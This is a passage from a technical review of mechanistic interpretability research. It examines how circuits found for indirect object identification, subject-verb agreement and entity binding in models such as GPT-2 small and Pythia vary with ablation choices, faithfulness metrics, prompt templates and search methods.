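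But both variants broaden the task only slightly, by adding more repeated names, so two increases of ten edges can't show whether growth would level off with other kinds of change. A faithfulness of 0.77 also leaves almost a quarter of the margin unexplained, and recovering the rest might take a different number of edges for each kind of prompt. Some of the added edges may be by-products of the search, like those Bayat Makou and colleagues found.

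### How the ablation changes the score

Other details of the ablation can change faithfulness, even on the original prompts. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) reviewed seven earlier studies, found that no two had used the same ablation procedure, and then retested the IOI circuit under several procedures.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating heads, which leaves unlisted edges between the remaining heads in place. When Miller and colleagues ablated those edges too, the median score rose well above 100%. The score fell when they ignored token positions or used values from individual prompts instead of average values. Prompts that name the subject first scored higher than prompts that name the indirect object first. Dividing the average margins, as Wang and colleagues did, gave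 a much lower score than computing a percentage for each prompt and averaging those. Scores for individual prompts varied enormously, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Researchers studying subject-verb agreement have since tried to explain such extreme scores.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its correct circuit is known. One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt. The circuit must include this edge if ablation sets its value to zero, because that destroys the information, but not if ablation substitutes the value from another prompt, because that value is identical. Similarly, zero ablation on IOI tests for the parts that make the model produce a name at all, while replacing activations with their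 average over IOI-like prompts preserves what those parts contribute.

They recommend testing a circuit at specific positions if the circuit was defined with them. This is sensible on the original templates, but it also makes S2 Hacking possible. A list of positions written for one sentence pattern omits any word that the pattern lacks, and the test treats the omission as a claim that the word is irrelevant.

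Circuit size is sensitive in the same way. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest IOI circuit, among the sizes they tried, with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. EAP-IG needed 6,498 edges, while Edge Pruning, which trains a mask over the edges, needed between 256 and 268. The figures of 110, 120 and 130 can reasonably be compared with one another, but none of them is the definitive size of the IOI circuit.

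### Prompts on which the circuit fails

The circuit can fail even on ordinary IOI prompts, without the extra repeated names chosen to challenge its algorithm. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for its worst cases. They paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts, which supply the values for ablated edges, and compared the circuit's output with the model's on all million pairs. They measured the difference with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.

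When the replacement prompt could have a different place and object as well as different names, the average divergence was 5.15 and the maximum was 14.64. This test was harsher than the original experiments, which changed only the names. In a second run that also changed only the names, the average fell to 0.59, but the maximum was still 8.83, more than 15 standard deviations above the average. In each of the second run's ten worst cases, the model's top answer was the right name and the circuit's was the subject. In one of them, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and Jacob then gives someone a necklace. The model's top answer is "Stephen", but the circuit's is "Jacob", and "Stephen" isn't among the circuit's top three.

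Many of the worst prompts involve a kiss or a necklace, and a breakdown of all the pairs by object also showed especially poor results for these two. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit, but several of the worst cases involve a basketball, so romance can't be the full explanation. The dataset had only eight objects, and other objects might give even worse results.

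A circuit for completing a range of years with a later year, also in GPT-2 small, was less fragile. In the same test, its maximum divergence was only 0.60 with matched replacements. A circuit for filling in function arguments in Python documentation, found in a small four-layer model, reached 9.97.

Zhang and colleagues later traced one way in which the object affects the answer. They looked at the 225 prompts, out of 26,000, on which GPT-2 small predicts the wrong name. The circuit of Wang and colleagues gave the same wrong answer on only 14.2% of these and the right name on the rest. Zhang and colleagues extended the circuit with a greedy search, adding 63 pairs of a head and a position. Some of these were heads already in the circuit, added at new positions, such as duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 0.10 at the indirect object. The extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, compared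 with a median of 29% for random extensions of similar structure. On prompts that the model gets right, the circuit's agreement with the model fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

Many of the errors that the extension newly reproduced depend on the object. The added heads pass information about the object to the S-inhibition heads, which then fail to steer the name movers away from the subject. Zhang and colleagues replaced this information with what the same heads would have carried if the object had been a snack, which restored the right name on 107 of the 137 errors. The object can therefore change which name gets suppressed, an effect the three-step algorithm doesn't include.

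These errors occur on the original templates, before the task is broadened. Reproducing most of them took 63 additions to the circuit, whereas DoubleIO and TripleIO required no new heads. However, Nainani and colleagues matched an average margin, while Zhang and colleagues matched individual wrong answers. How much a circuit grows therefore depends on how closely it has to match the model as well as on how varied the prompts are.

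### What later work has kept and revised

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, still uses the list of head types to check the heads found by six discovery algorithms. Later researchers have been less willing to treat all the templates as one task. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) splits the prompts into two datasets by the order of the names, because the same role falls at different positions in each. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* that name mover 9.9 receives different signals for the two orders, and that the circuit in a small Pythia model varies with the wording.

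The heads' roles also differ between models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) examined IOI in models with about a billion parameters. In Pythia, ablating the previous-token heads lowered performance by 82 percentage points, while ablating heads with attention patterns like those of name movers raised it by 7. In OLMo, ablating the previous-token heads did not lower performance, and the task depended on late heads that attend to the subject. The growth from 110 to 130 edges was found in GPT-2 small, and a model that relies on different heads might handle a second "Mary" differently.

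## Indirect object identification in fifteen wordings

The 26-head circuit for IOI is a single description of how the model handles prompts in 15 wordings and two name orders, so it can hide differences between prompts. Franco and colleagues looked for these differences by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt that the model answers correctly. Their dataset has 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of wording and name order.

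Some of the wordings are nearly identical. In one, two people have a long argument, "and afterwards" one speaks to the other. Another has a full stop before "Afterwards" but is otherwise essentially the same. Others mention the place first or call the two people friends. The name order is ABBA if the opening mentions the indirect object first ("Mary and John", where John is the giver) and BABA if it mentions the subject first. The models are GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Google's Gemma-2 2B.

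### Tracing the circuit of a single prompt

Most circuit-finding methods compare a prompt with a corrupted copy. ACC++, Franco and colleagues' method, needs only one run of the model and no corrupted copy. It works by explaining why each attention head attends where it does.

An attention head moves information from a source position *s* to a destination position *d*. Its raw attention score for this pair is $x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s$. Here $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions, and Ω is the head's query-key matrix, which is fixed after training. A softmax turns the scores for all possible sources into attention weights that sum to 1. ACC++ explains one weight at a time, such as the attention of name mover 9.9 from the final "to" to "Mary".

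1. Split the query-key matrix into simple terms by singular value decomposition, $\Omega = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$. GPT-2 small has 64 terms per head. Each one pairs a direction $u_k$ at the destination with a direction $v_k$ at the source.
2. Split the residual stream at the destination into the outputs of earlier components, and measure each output along each direction $u_k$. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. Head 9.9 has 117 heads and MLP blocks in the layers before it, which gives more than 7,000 candidates.
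3. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight, again using integrated gradients.
4. Remove candidates in order of their estimated contribution until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the explanation.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the source side, using the directions $v_k$.
6. Move upstream. If a selected signal comes from another attention head, explain that head's attention in the same way. The trace begins with the components that directly raise the right name's logit and ends when no attention is left to explain.

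The estimate in step 3 for candidate *i* is

$$a_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(c_{i,s} - \sum_j p_j(t)\, c_{i,j}\Big)\,dt.$$

Here $c_{i,j}$ is the candidate's contribution to the score of source *j*, and $p_j(t)$ is the attention weight on *j* when all scores are multiplied by *t*. The subtraction accounts for competition between sources. A signal that raises every source's score equally gets an estimate of zero, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

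The first version of the paper sets the threshold at 2.5/*d*, where *d* is the number of positions available to the head. With ten positions, the weight must fall below 0.25, which is 2.5 times an even share. Franco and colleagues based this choice on how attention weights are distributed in these models, and they say a more principled rule is still needed.

Each node of the finished circuit is a component at a particular token position, and each edge is a signal, so an edge records which direction carries the information as well as which two components it connects. ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to write a signal. Its stopping rule depends on attention weights rather than the model's answer, so these circuits can't be compared in size with circuits that reach a set level of faithfulness.

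### Name order in GPT-2, wording in Pythia

Franco and colleagues measure the distance between two prompts as one minus the Jaccard overlap of their circuits, counting each pair of an edge and a singular direction as a separate item. They then group the circuits by repeatedly merging the two closest groups. GPT-2's circuits split cleanly into an ABBA group and a BABA group. Pythia's circuits form more groups, which are small and follow the wording. Gemma's circuits don't group clearly by name order or wording.

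The first version of the paper gives average distances, which help show how strong these patterns are. In the table, 1 is the average distance between circuits across all of a model's prompts.

| Model | Average nodes per circuit | Distance within a name order | Distance within a wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92 | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.78 to 0.92 |
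| Gemma-2 2B | 94 | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.94 to 0.99 |

In GPT-2, the difference between name orders is consistent but small. If the average distance between circuits with the same name order is 0.97, the average between circuits with opposite orders must be about 1.03, a difference of 6%. Wording also matters in GPT-2, since several wordings have lower average distances than either name order. In Gemma, two prompts with the same wording have circuits almost as different as two prompts picked at random, so neither wording nor name order explains most of the variation.

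The groups look sharper when circuits are compared in finer units. Franco and colleagues also compared circuits by their heads and MLP blocks alone (GPT-2 small has 156), and different templates then looked much more alike. Comparing edges (10,296 possible ones, by their count) made the groups sharper, and adding the singular directions (658,944 possible combinations) made them sharper still. Much of the variation is therefore in how the heads are connected and what passes between them, which a list of heads doesn't show.

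In Pythia, a change of wording can add a step to the circuit. The word "to" occurs twice in "While Jack and Lewis were commuting to the station, Jack gave a snack to", but only once in a similar prompt where the two are working at a store. The circuits for both prompts use head 4.5 at the repeated name, but the first circuit also uses it at the final "to", and its output there reaches a later head. Franco and colleagues suggest that this extra step distinguishes the "to" before the recipient from the "to" before the station.

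### A representative circuit for each group

Franco and colleagues propose describing a group by one representative circuit, the member with the smallest total distance to the others:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_{c \in C} \sum_{c_i \in C} d(c_i, c),$$

where *C* is the set of circuits in the group and *d* is the distance between two of them. Because the representative is the circuit of an actual prompt, it can't blend parts that no single prompt uses together, as an average over prompts can. On the other hand, it gives no idea of how much the group varies.

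It can also exaggerate the difference between groups. For the two wordings about an argument, the comparison of Pythia's representatives covers 21 attending heads for the version with "and afterwards" and 8 for the version with the full stop, counting a head once for each position where it appears. Seven of the 8 have a counterpart among the 21. But the average circuits for these wordings have 77 and 61 nodes, which is proportionally a much smaller gap.

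In GPT-2, the representative circuits for the two name orders share many signals. The main exception is name mover head 9.9. When Franco and colleagues added up the signals arriving at each head's destination position in each circuit, the two totals for 9.9 pointed in roughly opposite directions.

The BABA representative comes from the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that Franco and colleagues label as the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", and the match draws head 9.9's attention to "Kelly". In an ABBA prompt, the right name comes first, so this label would pick out the wrong person. Head 9.9 instead receives signals with vaguer labels, such as words that repeat or mirror an earlier element.

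A language model wrote these labels after seeing the passages in which each signal is strongest. For the "second item" signal, the passages include pairs of variables in computer code, such as ballX and ballY, and the protein names IRS-1 and IRS-2. In a larger test, a second language model used such labels to try to tell examples where a signal was strong from random ones. Its median accuracy was 70% on GPT-2's signals, where guessing would give 50%. The labels did better than chance for 63% of signals in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. Franco and colleagues call the labels suggestive.

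They conclude that the two name orders feed the same head through different mechanisms. However, the hand-traced circuit allows a simpler explanation of the opposite signals. Head 8.6 is one of that circuit's S-inhibition heads, which signal to the name movers which position to avoid. That position is the first of the pair in BABA and the second in ABBA, so a single mechanism that signals "first" or "second" would also give 9.9 opposite inputs. This doesn't explain every difference between the two representatives.

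### Many subgraphs for the same prompts

Circuits can differ even when the task and prompts stay the same, which is a broader objection to inferring different mechanisms from different circuits. Chen and colleagues had to penalise overlap to get their two nearly separate subgraphs for IOI, but they also ran the search 20 times without the penalty, from different random starting points. These subgraphs averaged 987 edges and 99.95% accuracy, but only 20 edges were in all of them. Together they contained 6,560 different edges, so each edge appeared in about three of the 20 subgraphs on average.

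Search methods without random starting points are also sensitive to details that should not matter. EAP's circuits changed when Chen and colleagues replaced only the names in the prompts, and the circuits overlapped less as they allowed more edges. ACDC, an older method that removes edges one at a time, produced different circuits when it visited the heads of a layer in a different order.

Chen and colleagues argue mathematically that this should be expected. If edges contribute roughly additively to the answer, a subgraph's answer depends on the sum of its edges' contributions. A large model has so many possible subgraphs that many of them must have nearly the same sum. The model also favours the right name by some margin, so small differences between the sums don't change the answer.

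The argument is strongest when the circuit only has to produce the right name. Using Edge Pruning, Chen and colleagues first rewarded only the right answer, then rewarded matching the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The lowest overlap between the subgraphs from any two runs rose from 6% to 34% under the stricter objective, so part of the non-uniqueness comes from the weaker one.

Their three-edge subgraph runs from the input through the first MLP block to head 10.7 and then to the output. With every other edge set to zero, it picks the right name 86.7% of the time, even though 10.7 is a negative name mover in the hand-traced circuit, meaning that it lowers the right name's logit in the intact model. A likely explanation is that, without its usual inputs, the head attends evenly to all words and lowers the logit of each name it encounters. John occurs twice and Mary once, so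 John's logit would fall further. If so, the subgraph solves IOI by penalising repetition, and it would have little basis for choosing between the names if the prompt also mentioned Mary twice.

Removing these three edges from the IOI subgraphs that Chen and colleagues had already found cut the average accuracy to 52.3%. They then excluded all three edges from the search. When the dataset mixed the two name orders, they found no subgraph with an accuracy above 80%, but they did find accurate subgraphs for each order separately. This does not necessarily show that ABBA and BABA have separate mechanisms, because a dataset with only one name order is also an easier task. In ABBA prompts the answer is always the first name, so a subgraph can succeed without detecting which name is repeated.

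Despite these results, the groups of Franco and colleagues are still good evidence that name order and wording affect the signals inside the model, but they are weaker evidence that the model has a separate way of finding the right name for each group. ACC++ has no random starting point, and arbitrary choices between equally good routes would scatter the circuits, not sort them by name order. But a small, systematic difference in the input can push a search towards the same choice every time. This seems to have happened with the copying circuits for rare and common tokens, whose extra edges were mostly by-products of the search.

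### Which variants fail to transfer

Transfer is better evidence than edge overlap because it tests what a circuit can do. If two circuits share few edges but each works on the other's prompts, their differences hardly matter for the task. Rai and colleagues' 136-pair test includes 21 comparisons between IOI variants, seven for each model.

| Model | Both directions | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
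| GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 14 | 4 |

The seven variants are ordinary prompts with two names, prompts with three names, prompts with an extra sentence about the indirect object, prompts in each of the two name orders, passive sentences, and prompts with letters instead of names. Rai and colleagues compare variants only if they differ in the same respect.

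Names and letters fail in both directions in all three models. Difficulty can't explain this, since each model answers at least 99.8% of the letter prompts correctly. Llama also has a second two-way failure, between two other variants.

A letter prompt ends with "Person X gave a drink to Person", and the answer is "Y". Rai and colleagues classify this as a change of domain, but it also changes the prompt's structure. The model now makes its prediction at the word "Person", which has already appeared three times, each time followed by a letter. Heads that attend to what followed earlier occurrences of the current word can therefore find both candidate letters. The ordinary prompt ends with "to", which doesn't lead these heads to the names. The failure could therefore come from the repeated "Person" as much as from the letters. Replacing the names with single letters, without "Person", would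 separate the two explanations.

In GPT-2, no pair transfers in both directions, and only the comparison with letters fails in both. The comparison between the ABBA and BABA name orders must therefore be one of the six that transfer in one direction. So one order's circuit works about as well on the other order as that order's own circuit does. This argues against two unrelated mechanisms, although the more general circuit might contain separate parts for each order.

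A failed transfer is less conclusive than a successful one. Many subgraphs can do IOI, so two circuits may fail on each other's prompts even though a third, which the search didn't select, works on both. The three-edge subgraph would probably fail on prompts that repeat both names, but that would show a weakness in the subgraph, not a change in how the model does the task. To show that a model uses separate mechanisms, researchers would also need to ablate the parts specific to one variant in the full model and check that performance drops only on that variant.

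### The same heads with different signals

The different circuits for each name order need not contradict the results for repeated names, where the same 26 heads served all three kinds of prompt and the circuit only gained edges. The two studies changed the prompts in different ways. Swapping the names changes which position holds the answer, while repeating "Mary" adds a second duplicated name.

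They also described the circuits in different units. When Franco and colleagues compared their circuits by heads and MLP blocks, they too found considerable reuse across templates. The differences became clear only when they compared edges and signal directions. Head 9.9, for example, is in both circuits, but its inputs are nearly opposite, which a search for heads alone would not show. The searches on prompts that repeat "Mary" did not include signals, so it's quite possible that the 26 heads also receive different signals on those prompts.

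Rai and colleagues tested similar prompts at the level of edges. In one variant, an extra sentence mentions the indirect object a second time, for example by having Mary talk on the phone. In GPT-2, the comparison between this variant and ordinary prompts must also be one of the six one-way transfers. A circuit that reuses the same heads and adds some edges would produce that result, which is consistent with the growth from 110 to 120 edges.

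Franco and colleagues made a much larger change in wording by translating the IOI prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese, then traced them in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits again reused many of the same components with different signals across all four languages. The circuits grouped first by name order, regardless of language, and then by language within each order. Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed the most. Across the six pairs of languages, circuits differed more when the languages were further apart in syntax (a correlation of 0.83) and ancestry (0.88), though six pairs are too few to firmly establish the pattern.

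## Subject-verb agreement: sampling noise or different circuits

Part of the difference between two circuits comes from the method that found them. In IOI, changing only the random starting point or the order in which the search visited heads changed which edges it kept. To show that a new wording requires a new circuit, researchers need to know how much the circuit varies between searches when the wording stays the same. Subject-verb agreement, in which the model chooses between singular and plural verbs, is a convenient task for measuring this because the prompts are short and come in many sentence patterns.

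Wu and colleagues use 30 templates built on 11 sentence patterns. Four of the patterns appear twice, and each appearance has a singular and a plural version. The shortest prompt is "The" and a noun, while others put a phrase or a clause between the subject and the verb. The metric is the total probability of correct verb forms minus that of incorrect ones.

### How much a circuit changes anyway

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that a circuit is a statistical estimate and should come with a measure of its uncertainty. In an earlier version, from October 2025, they ran EAP-IG repeatedly on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using agreement, IOI and greater-than tasks. In the greater-than task, the model completes a range of years with a later year. The table gives averages over tasks and models. Circuit error is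 the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

| What changed between runs | Jaccard overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, redrawn with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

By these averages, paraphrasing changed the circuits no more than drawing new prompts did. However, Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts because they considered them too simple, so the last row covers fewer tasks than the others. The low overlap in the first row is surprising, since those runs all drew on the same prompts. Part of the reason may be that redrawing with replacement leaves out about 37% of the prompts each time and repeats others, so each run has less varied data.

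They also varied the search settings while keeping the data fixed. On the instruction-tuned Llama model, they tried seven combinations of attribution method, averaging rule and ablation, and compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. The other six circuits' overlap with the typical one ranged from 0.53 to 0.96 for agreement and from 0.09 to 0.57 for greater-than, so the agreement circuits appear more stable. However, the agreement circuits had only 16 to 25 edges and disagreed with the model on 73% to 76% of the prompts. Because these circuits mostly fail at the task, their overlap is weak evidence of how much a faithful circuit would vary.

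Stability isn't evidence of quality either. In another test on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues replaced the corrupted prompt with random noise added to the token vectors. Strong noise made the resulting circuits more alike, but they performed poorly.

The 2026 version adds exact patching of every edge for IOI in GPT-2 small. Even without approximation, an edge's effect varied widely from prompt to prompt. Some of the instability therefore comes from real differences between prompts, and a better approximation can't remove it.

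### A steadier way to score edges

The approximation itself can still be improved. Because EAP-IG uses a plain average of the gradients, every step from the corrupted prompt to the clean one gets equal weight, even if the edge's value hardly moves in one step and jumps in the next. CEAP, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, multiplies each step's gradient by the change during that step. They call the result the edge's conductance. For a single number *a* carried by an edge, the score is

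$$S_{\text{CEAP}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k),$$

where $a^k$ is the value after *k* of *K* steps and $g^k$ is the gradient of the metric at that point.

Wu and colleagues give an example where the difference matters. A small function adds the outputs of two branches, A and B, as its input increases from 0 to 3 in steps of 1.

| | Change per step | Gradient per step | True effect | EAP-IG score | CEAP score |
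|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch A | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 0, 1 | 2/3 | 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9 | 2/3 |
| Branch B | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 | 1 |

Branch A makes its biggest move in the second step, when the output doesn't respond to it at all. EAP-IG multiplies that move by the average gradient anyway, and so ranks A above B, although patching B would change the output more. CEAP ranks them correctly. (The paper prints the EAP-IG scores as 10/3 and 3, which are three times too large, but the order is the same.)

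Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always gives the right order when the branches simply add up. A transformer's layers also feed into one another, so the proof doesn't cover a whole model. They tested CEAP on agreement, IOI and greater-than in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts, found a circuit on each sample and measured the overlap of all six pairs of circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often clearly more.

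They were not consistently more faithful, though. In GPT-2 XL, CEAP reached low unfaithfulness with fewer edges on nearly all the agreement templates, but the results for IOI and greater-than were inconclusive. Wu and colleagues point out that both methods score an edge along a path on which the whole model changes together, but the model leaves that path once the experimenter patches the edges outside the circuit.

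### Extreme scores on single prompts

A circuit with a good average score can still score very poorly on individual prompts, as Miller and colleagues found for IOI. Averaging over different prompts cannot be the only cause, because extreme scores remained when Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each agreement prompt. In GPT-2 small, most circuits of about 826 edges for one plural template had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20. For the same prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.27 with only 31 edges and around 80 at some larger sizes.

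The worst unfaithfulness scores arise mainly because the metric divides by the shift in the full model's preference between the corrupted and clean prompts, which can be very small. If the circuit misses this shift by 0.1, the unfaithfulness is 0.2 when the model's shift is 0.5, but 20 when the model's shift is 0.005. The data fit this explanation, since the worst scores were on prompts with small shifts, even though the absolute gap between circuit and model generally grew with the size of the shift.

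The edges also contribute in different proportions on these prompts. When the model's preference is stronger, the increase comes mostly from the highest-ranked edges, while the many weak edges contribute about the same amount. The weak edges therefore make up a larger share of the total when the preference is weak, and a circuit of fixed size leaves out more of that total. Wu and colleagues call this selective contribution scaling.

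They recommend dividing the summed gap by the summed shift over all prompts, which gives little weight to prompts where the model barely has a preference. However, opposite errors cancel in this measure. Suppose a circuit falls short by 0.1 on the prompt with a shift of 0.5 and overshoots by 0.1 on the prompt with a shift of 0.005. The average unfaithfulness is 10.1, which is far too high, but the pooled figure is 0, even though the circuit is wrong on both prompts. Adding up the absolute gaps before dividing would give about 0.4.

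### Two groups of templates

CEAP reduces the noise from resampling, and most of the extreme scores come from the formula, but neither the noise nor the formula explains the differences between templates. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, at a size where average unfaithfulness fell below 0.2, and compared every pair. The templates formed two clearly separate groups, and circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. Sampling noise would also have lowered the overlap within groups, so it can't explain the split.

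Low overlap doesn't establish a difference in function, but Wu and colleagues also give one example of a failed transfer. They took the circuit from "The senators like to watch television shows and" and tested it on "The teachers the parent" (as in "The teachers the parent likes"). The full model favours the right verb form on the second prompt by 0.12, and that prompt's own circuit favours it by 0.07. The senators circuit favours the wrong form by 0.22, a reversal too large to come from the scoring formula. Transfer in the other direction went fairly well. The teachers circuit favours the right verb on the senators prompt by 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the full model. The two circuits share 164 edges, an overlap of 0.126, about eleven times what chance would produce. A single pair can't show how common such failures are.

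The sentence patterns also differ in what the model has to do. In 12 of the 30 templates, including the one about the teachers, the verb agrees with the last word of the prompt, so the subject's number is already available at the position where the model makes its prediction. In the rest, the subject comes earlier, and attention heads have to move information about its number to that position, often past another noun. In the senators prompt, the verb "like" also indicates the subject's number.

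The corrupted prompts differ accordingly, changing only the last noun in the teachers prompt but both the first noun and its verb in the senators prompt. Edge scores measure only the paths where the clean and corrupted prompts differ, so the choice of corrupted prompt could explain some of the difference between the circuits. If the two groups divide by the subject's position, they may reflect two different problems that are both called subject-verb agreement.

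### Do endless templates rule out a complete circuit?

Wu and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion. Different templates use different circuits, and people can phrase a task in endlessly many ways, so a complete circuit for the task may be unattainable. They call finding one impossible in their conference abstract, but say only that it may be challenging in the full paper's abstract. They worry that steering a model by altering a task's circuit may have unexpected effects on untested templates.

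The argument also requires that the number of distinct circuits keep growing as templates are added. An endless supply of sentences doesn't guarantee this, because a finite set of components can handle endlessly many sentences. The full model is trivially a complete circuit, since it matches its own performance on every template, so the question is whether a small part of the model is enough.

Wu and colleagues don't measure this growth, and their results for agreement give some reason to doubt it. Thirty templates produced two main groups, with smaller differences inside them. For greater-than, the "templates" differ only in the tens digit of the starting year. The circuits for the digits 1 to 9 vary gradually, without clear boundaries, so the number of distinct circuits depends on where one draws them.

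A direct test would be to find circuits on 5, 10 and then 20 of the agreement templates, combine the circuits at each stage, and test the combined circuit on the remaining 10 templates. If the combined circuit soon stopped growing and remained faithful on the unseen templates, the lack of a final template would hardly matter. If it kept growing at a steady rate, the pessimistic conclusion would have much better support.

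Wu and colleagues also suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Every task would then have one circuit by definition, and researchers would have to ask how many such tasks subject-verb agreement contains.

### Common and rare nouns

Bayat Makou and colleagues reached a nearly opposite conclusion about subject-verb agreement. They had first found that copying circuits for rare words worked on prompts with common words, and vice versa. They then repeated the main part of that experiment with agreement.

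Each agreement prompt has six tokens, with a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, and the model chooses between "is" and "are". The sentence pattern is fixed, and only the frequency of the nouns in the training data changes. As in the copying experiment, there were four frequency bands, a control, and 75 circuits from five Pythia models. On average, the circuits kept about 90% to 94% of their model's accuracy, and removing a circuit's edges from the model left less than 1% of it.

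The main comparison covers the low, medium and high bands, in which the nouns have matching lengths. To measure transfer, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges shared by all three bands' circuits and added the edges found in only one band's circuit. They then divided the average gain in accuracy on the other two bands by the gain on that band. A ratio of 1 means the added edges help the other bands, on average, as much as their own.

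| Model | Mean edges | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-160M | 99 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.992 |
| Pythia-410M | 133 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.942 |
| Pythia-1B | 151 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.961 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 386 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.982 |

Circuits found on different bands overlapped only slightly less than circuits from repeated searches on the same band. Circuits were at most 1.9 percentage points more accurate on the band they were found on than on the others, and this advantage was statistically significant only in Pythia-410M.

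The edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were also enough for the task, recovering between 99.6% and 103.8% of the circuits' accuracy on average. The edges that appeared in all five recovered much less. This fits the idea that the model has interchangeable routes, because an edge could then matter for the task and still be missing from one of the five circuits.

In Pythia-160M, the mean circuit size rose from 92 edges for low-frequency nouns to 109 for high-frequency ones. This 18% increase matches the IOI circuit's growth from 110 to 130 edges when the prompt mentioned Mary three times. In the agreement task, however, only the vocabulary changed, and the circuits still transferred. The trend is the reverse of the copying task's, where rarer words gave larger circuits, and it doesn't appear consistently in the other models. A modest rise in edge count is therefore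 weak evidence that the model is doing anything new, unless repeated searches show the same rise.

These results don't refute Wu and colleagues, because the two studies changed different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the subject in the same place in every prompt, so they never tested their circuits on a new sentence pattern. They also measured accuracy, which is a looser standard than faithfulness, though transfer between sentence patterns could fail by either measure. Settling the disagreement would take a study that combines a range of sentence patterns with systematic transfer tests and a search for a shared core, and neither study did this.

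Some evidence suggests that agreement circuits can survive a larger change in wording. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Ferrando and Costa-jussà, who found consistent agreement circuits for English and Spanish in Gemma 2B, with a shared internal direction for the subject's number.

### Models with few nonzero weights

A different kind of training might make a model use one circuit for all templates. Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero and reported smaller task circuits than in ordinary dense models. One way to get a smaller circuit would be to merge the separate circuits for different templates. Wu and colleagues tested this idea with CEAP on Gao and colleagues' models, which write computer code.

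The comparison used two Python tasks. In one, the model closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the other, it has to distinguish "else", which needs a colon and a new line, from "elif", which needs a condition. Every circuit contained about 5.2% of the model's edges. The table shows the average overlap between circuits from different templates of the same task.

| Model | Quotation marks | Else or elif |
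|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million | 0.342 | 0.450 |
| Dense, larger | 0.369 | 0.393 |
| Dense, smaller | 0.375 | 0.416 |

Sparse models with fewer nonzero weights have more overlap between templates. But no sparse model has as much overlap as the dense models on quotation marks, and only the sparsest has more than both dense models on "else" and "elif". The fairest comparison is between the sparse model with 3.7 million nonzero weights and the larger dense model, because they predict text about equally well. The sparse model has less overlap on quotation marks and almost the same overlap on "else" and "elif". When Gao and colleagues also forced most of the activations to zero, the overlap fell further.

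Even the rise in overlap among the sparse models may not mean that template circuits are merging. Overlap between circuits for the two unrelated tasks also rose, to about the level seen between templates of the quotation-mark task. A model with few usable weights may reuse the same components across tasks, in which case its circuits would overlap more even if it still handled each template separately.

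The circuit size makes the overlap figures harder to interpret. Every circuit contained 5.2% of the edges and was almost perfectly faithful, with an average unfaithfulness of at most 0.032, so many of those edges may be unnecessary for the task. Smaller circuits would show more clearly whether the essential edges are the same across templates.

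## Entity binding as the list gets longer

The sentence patterns in the agreement experiments differed in several ways at once, so it was hard to tell which difference changed the circuit. Entity binding allows a simpler comparison. The model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to complete "Box D contains the" with "key". Researchers can lengthen the list or ask about a different box without changing anything else.

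### A single mechanism based on position

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same abstract label, called a binding ID, and answers a question about box D by retrieving the object with the same label as D. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes similar labels that mark an entity as the first or second of its kind. On this account, "key" and "D" both carry a label meaning "first", which the model uses to retrieve one from the other.

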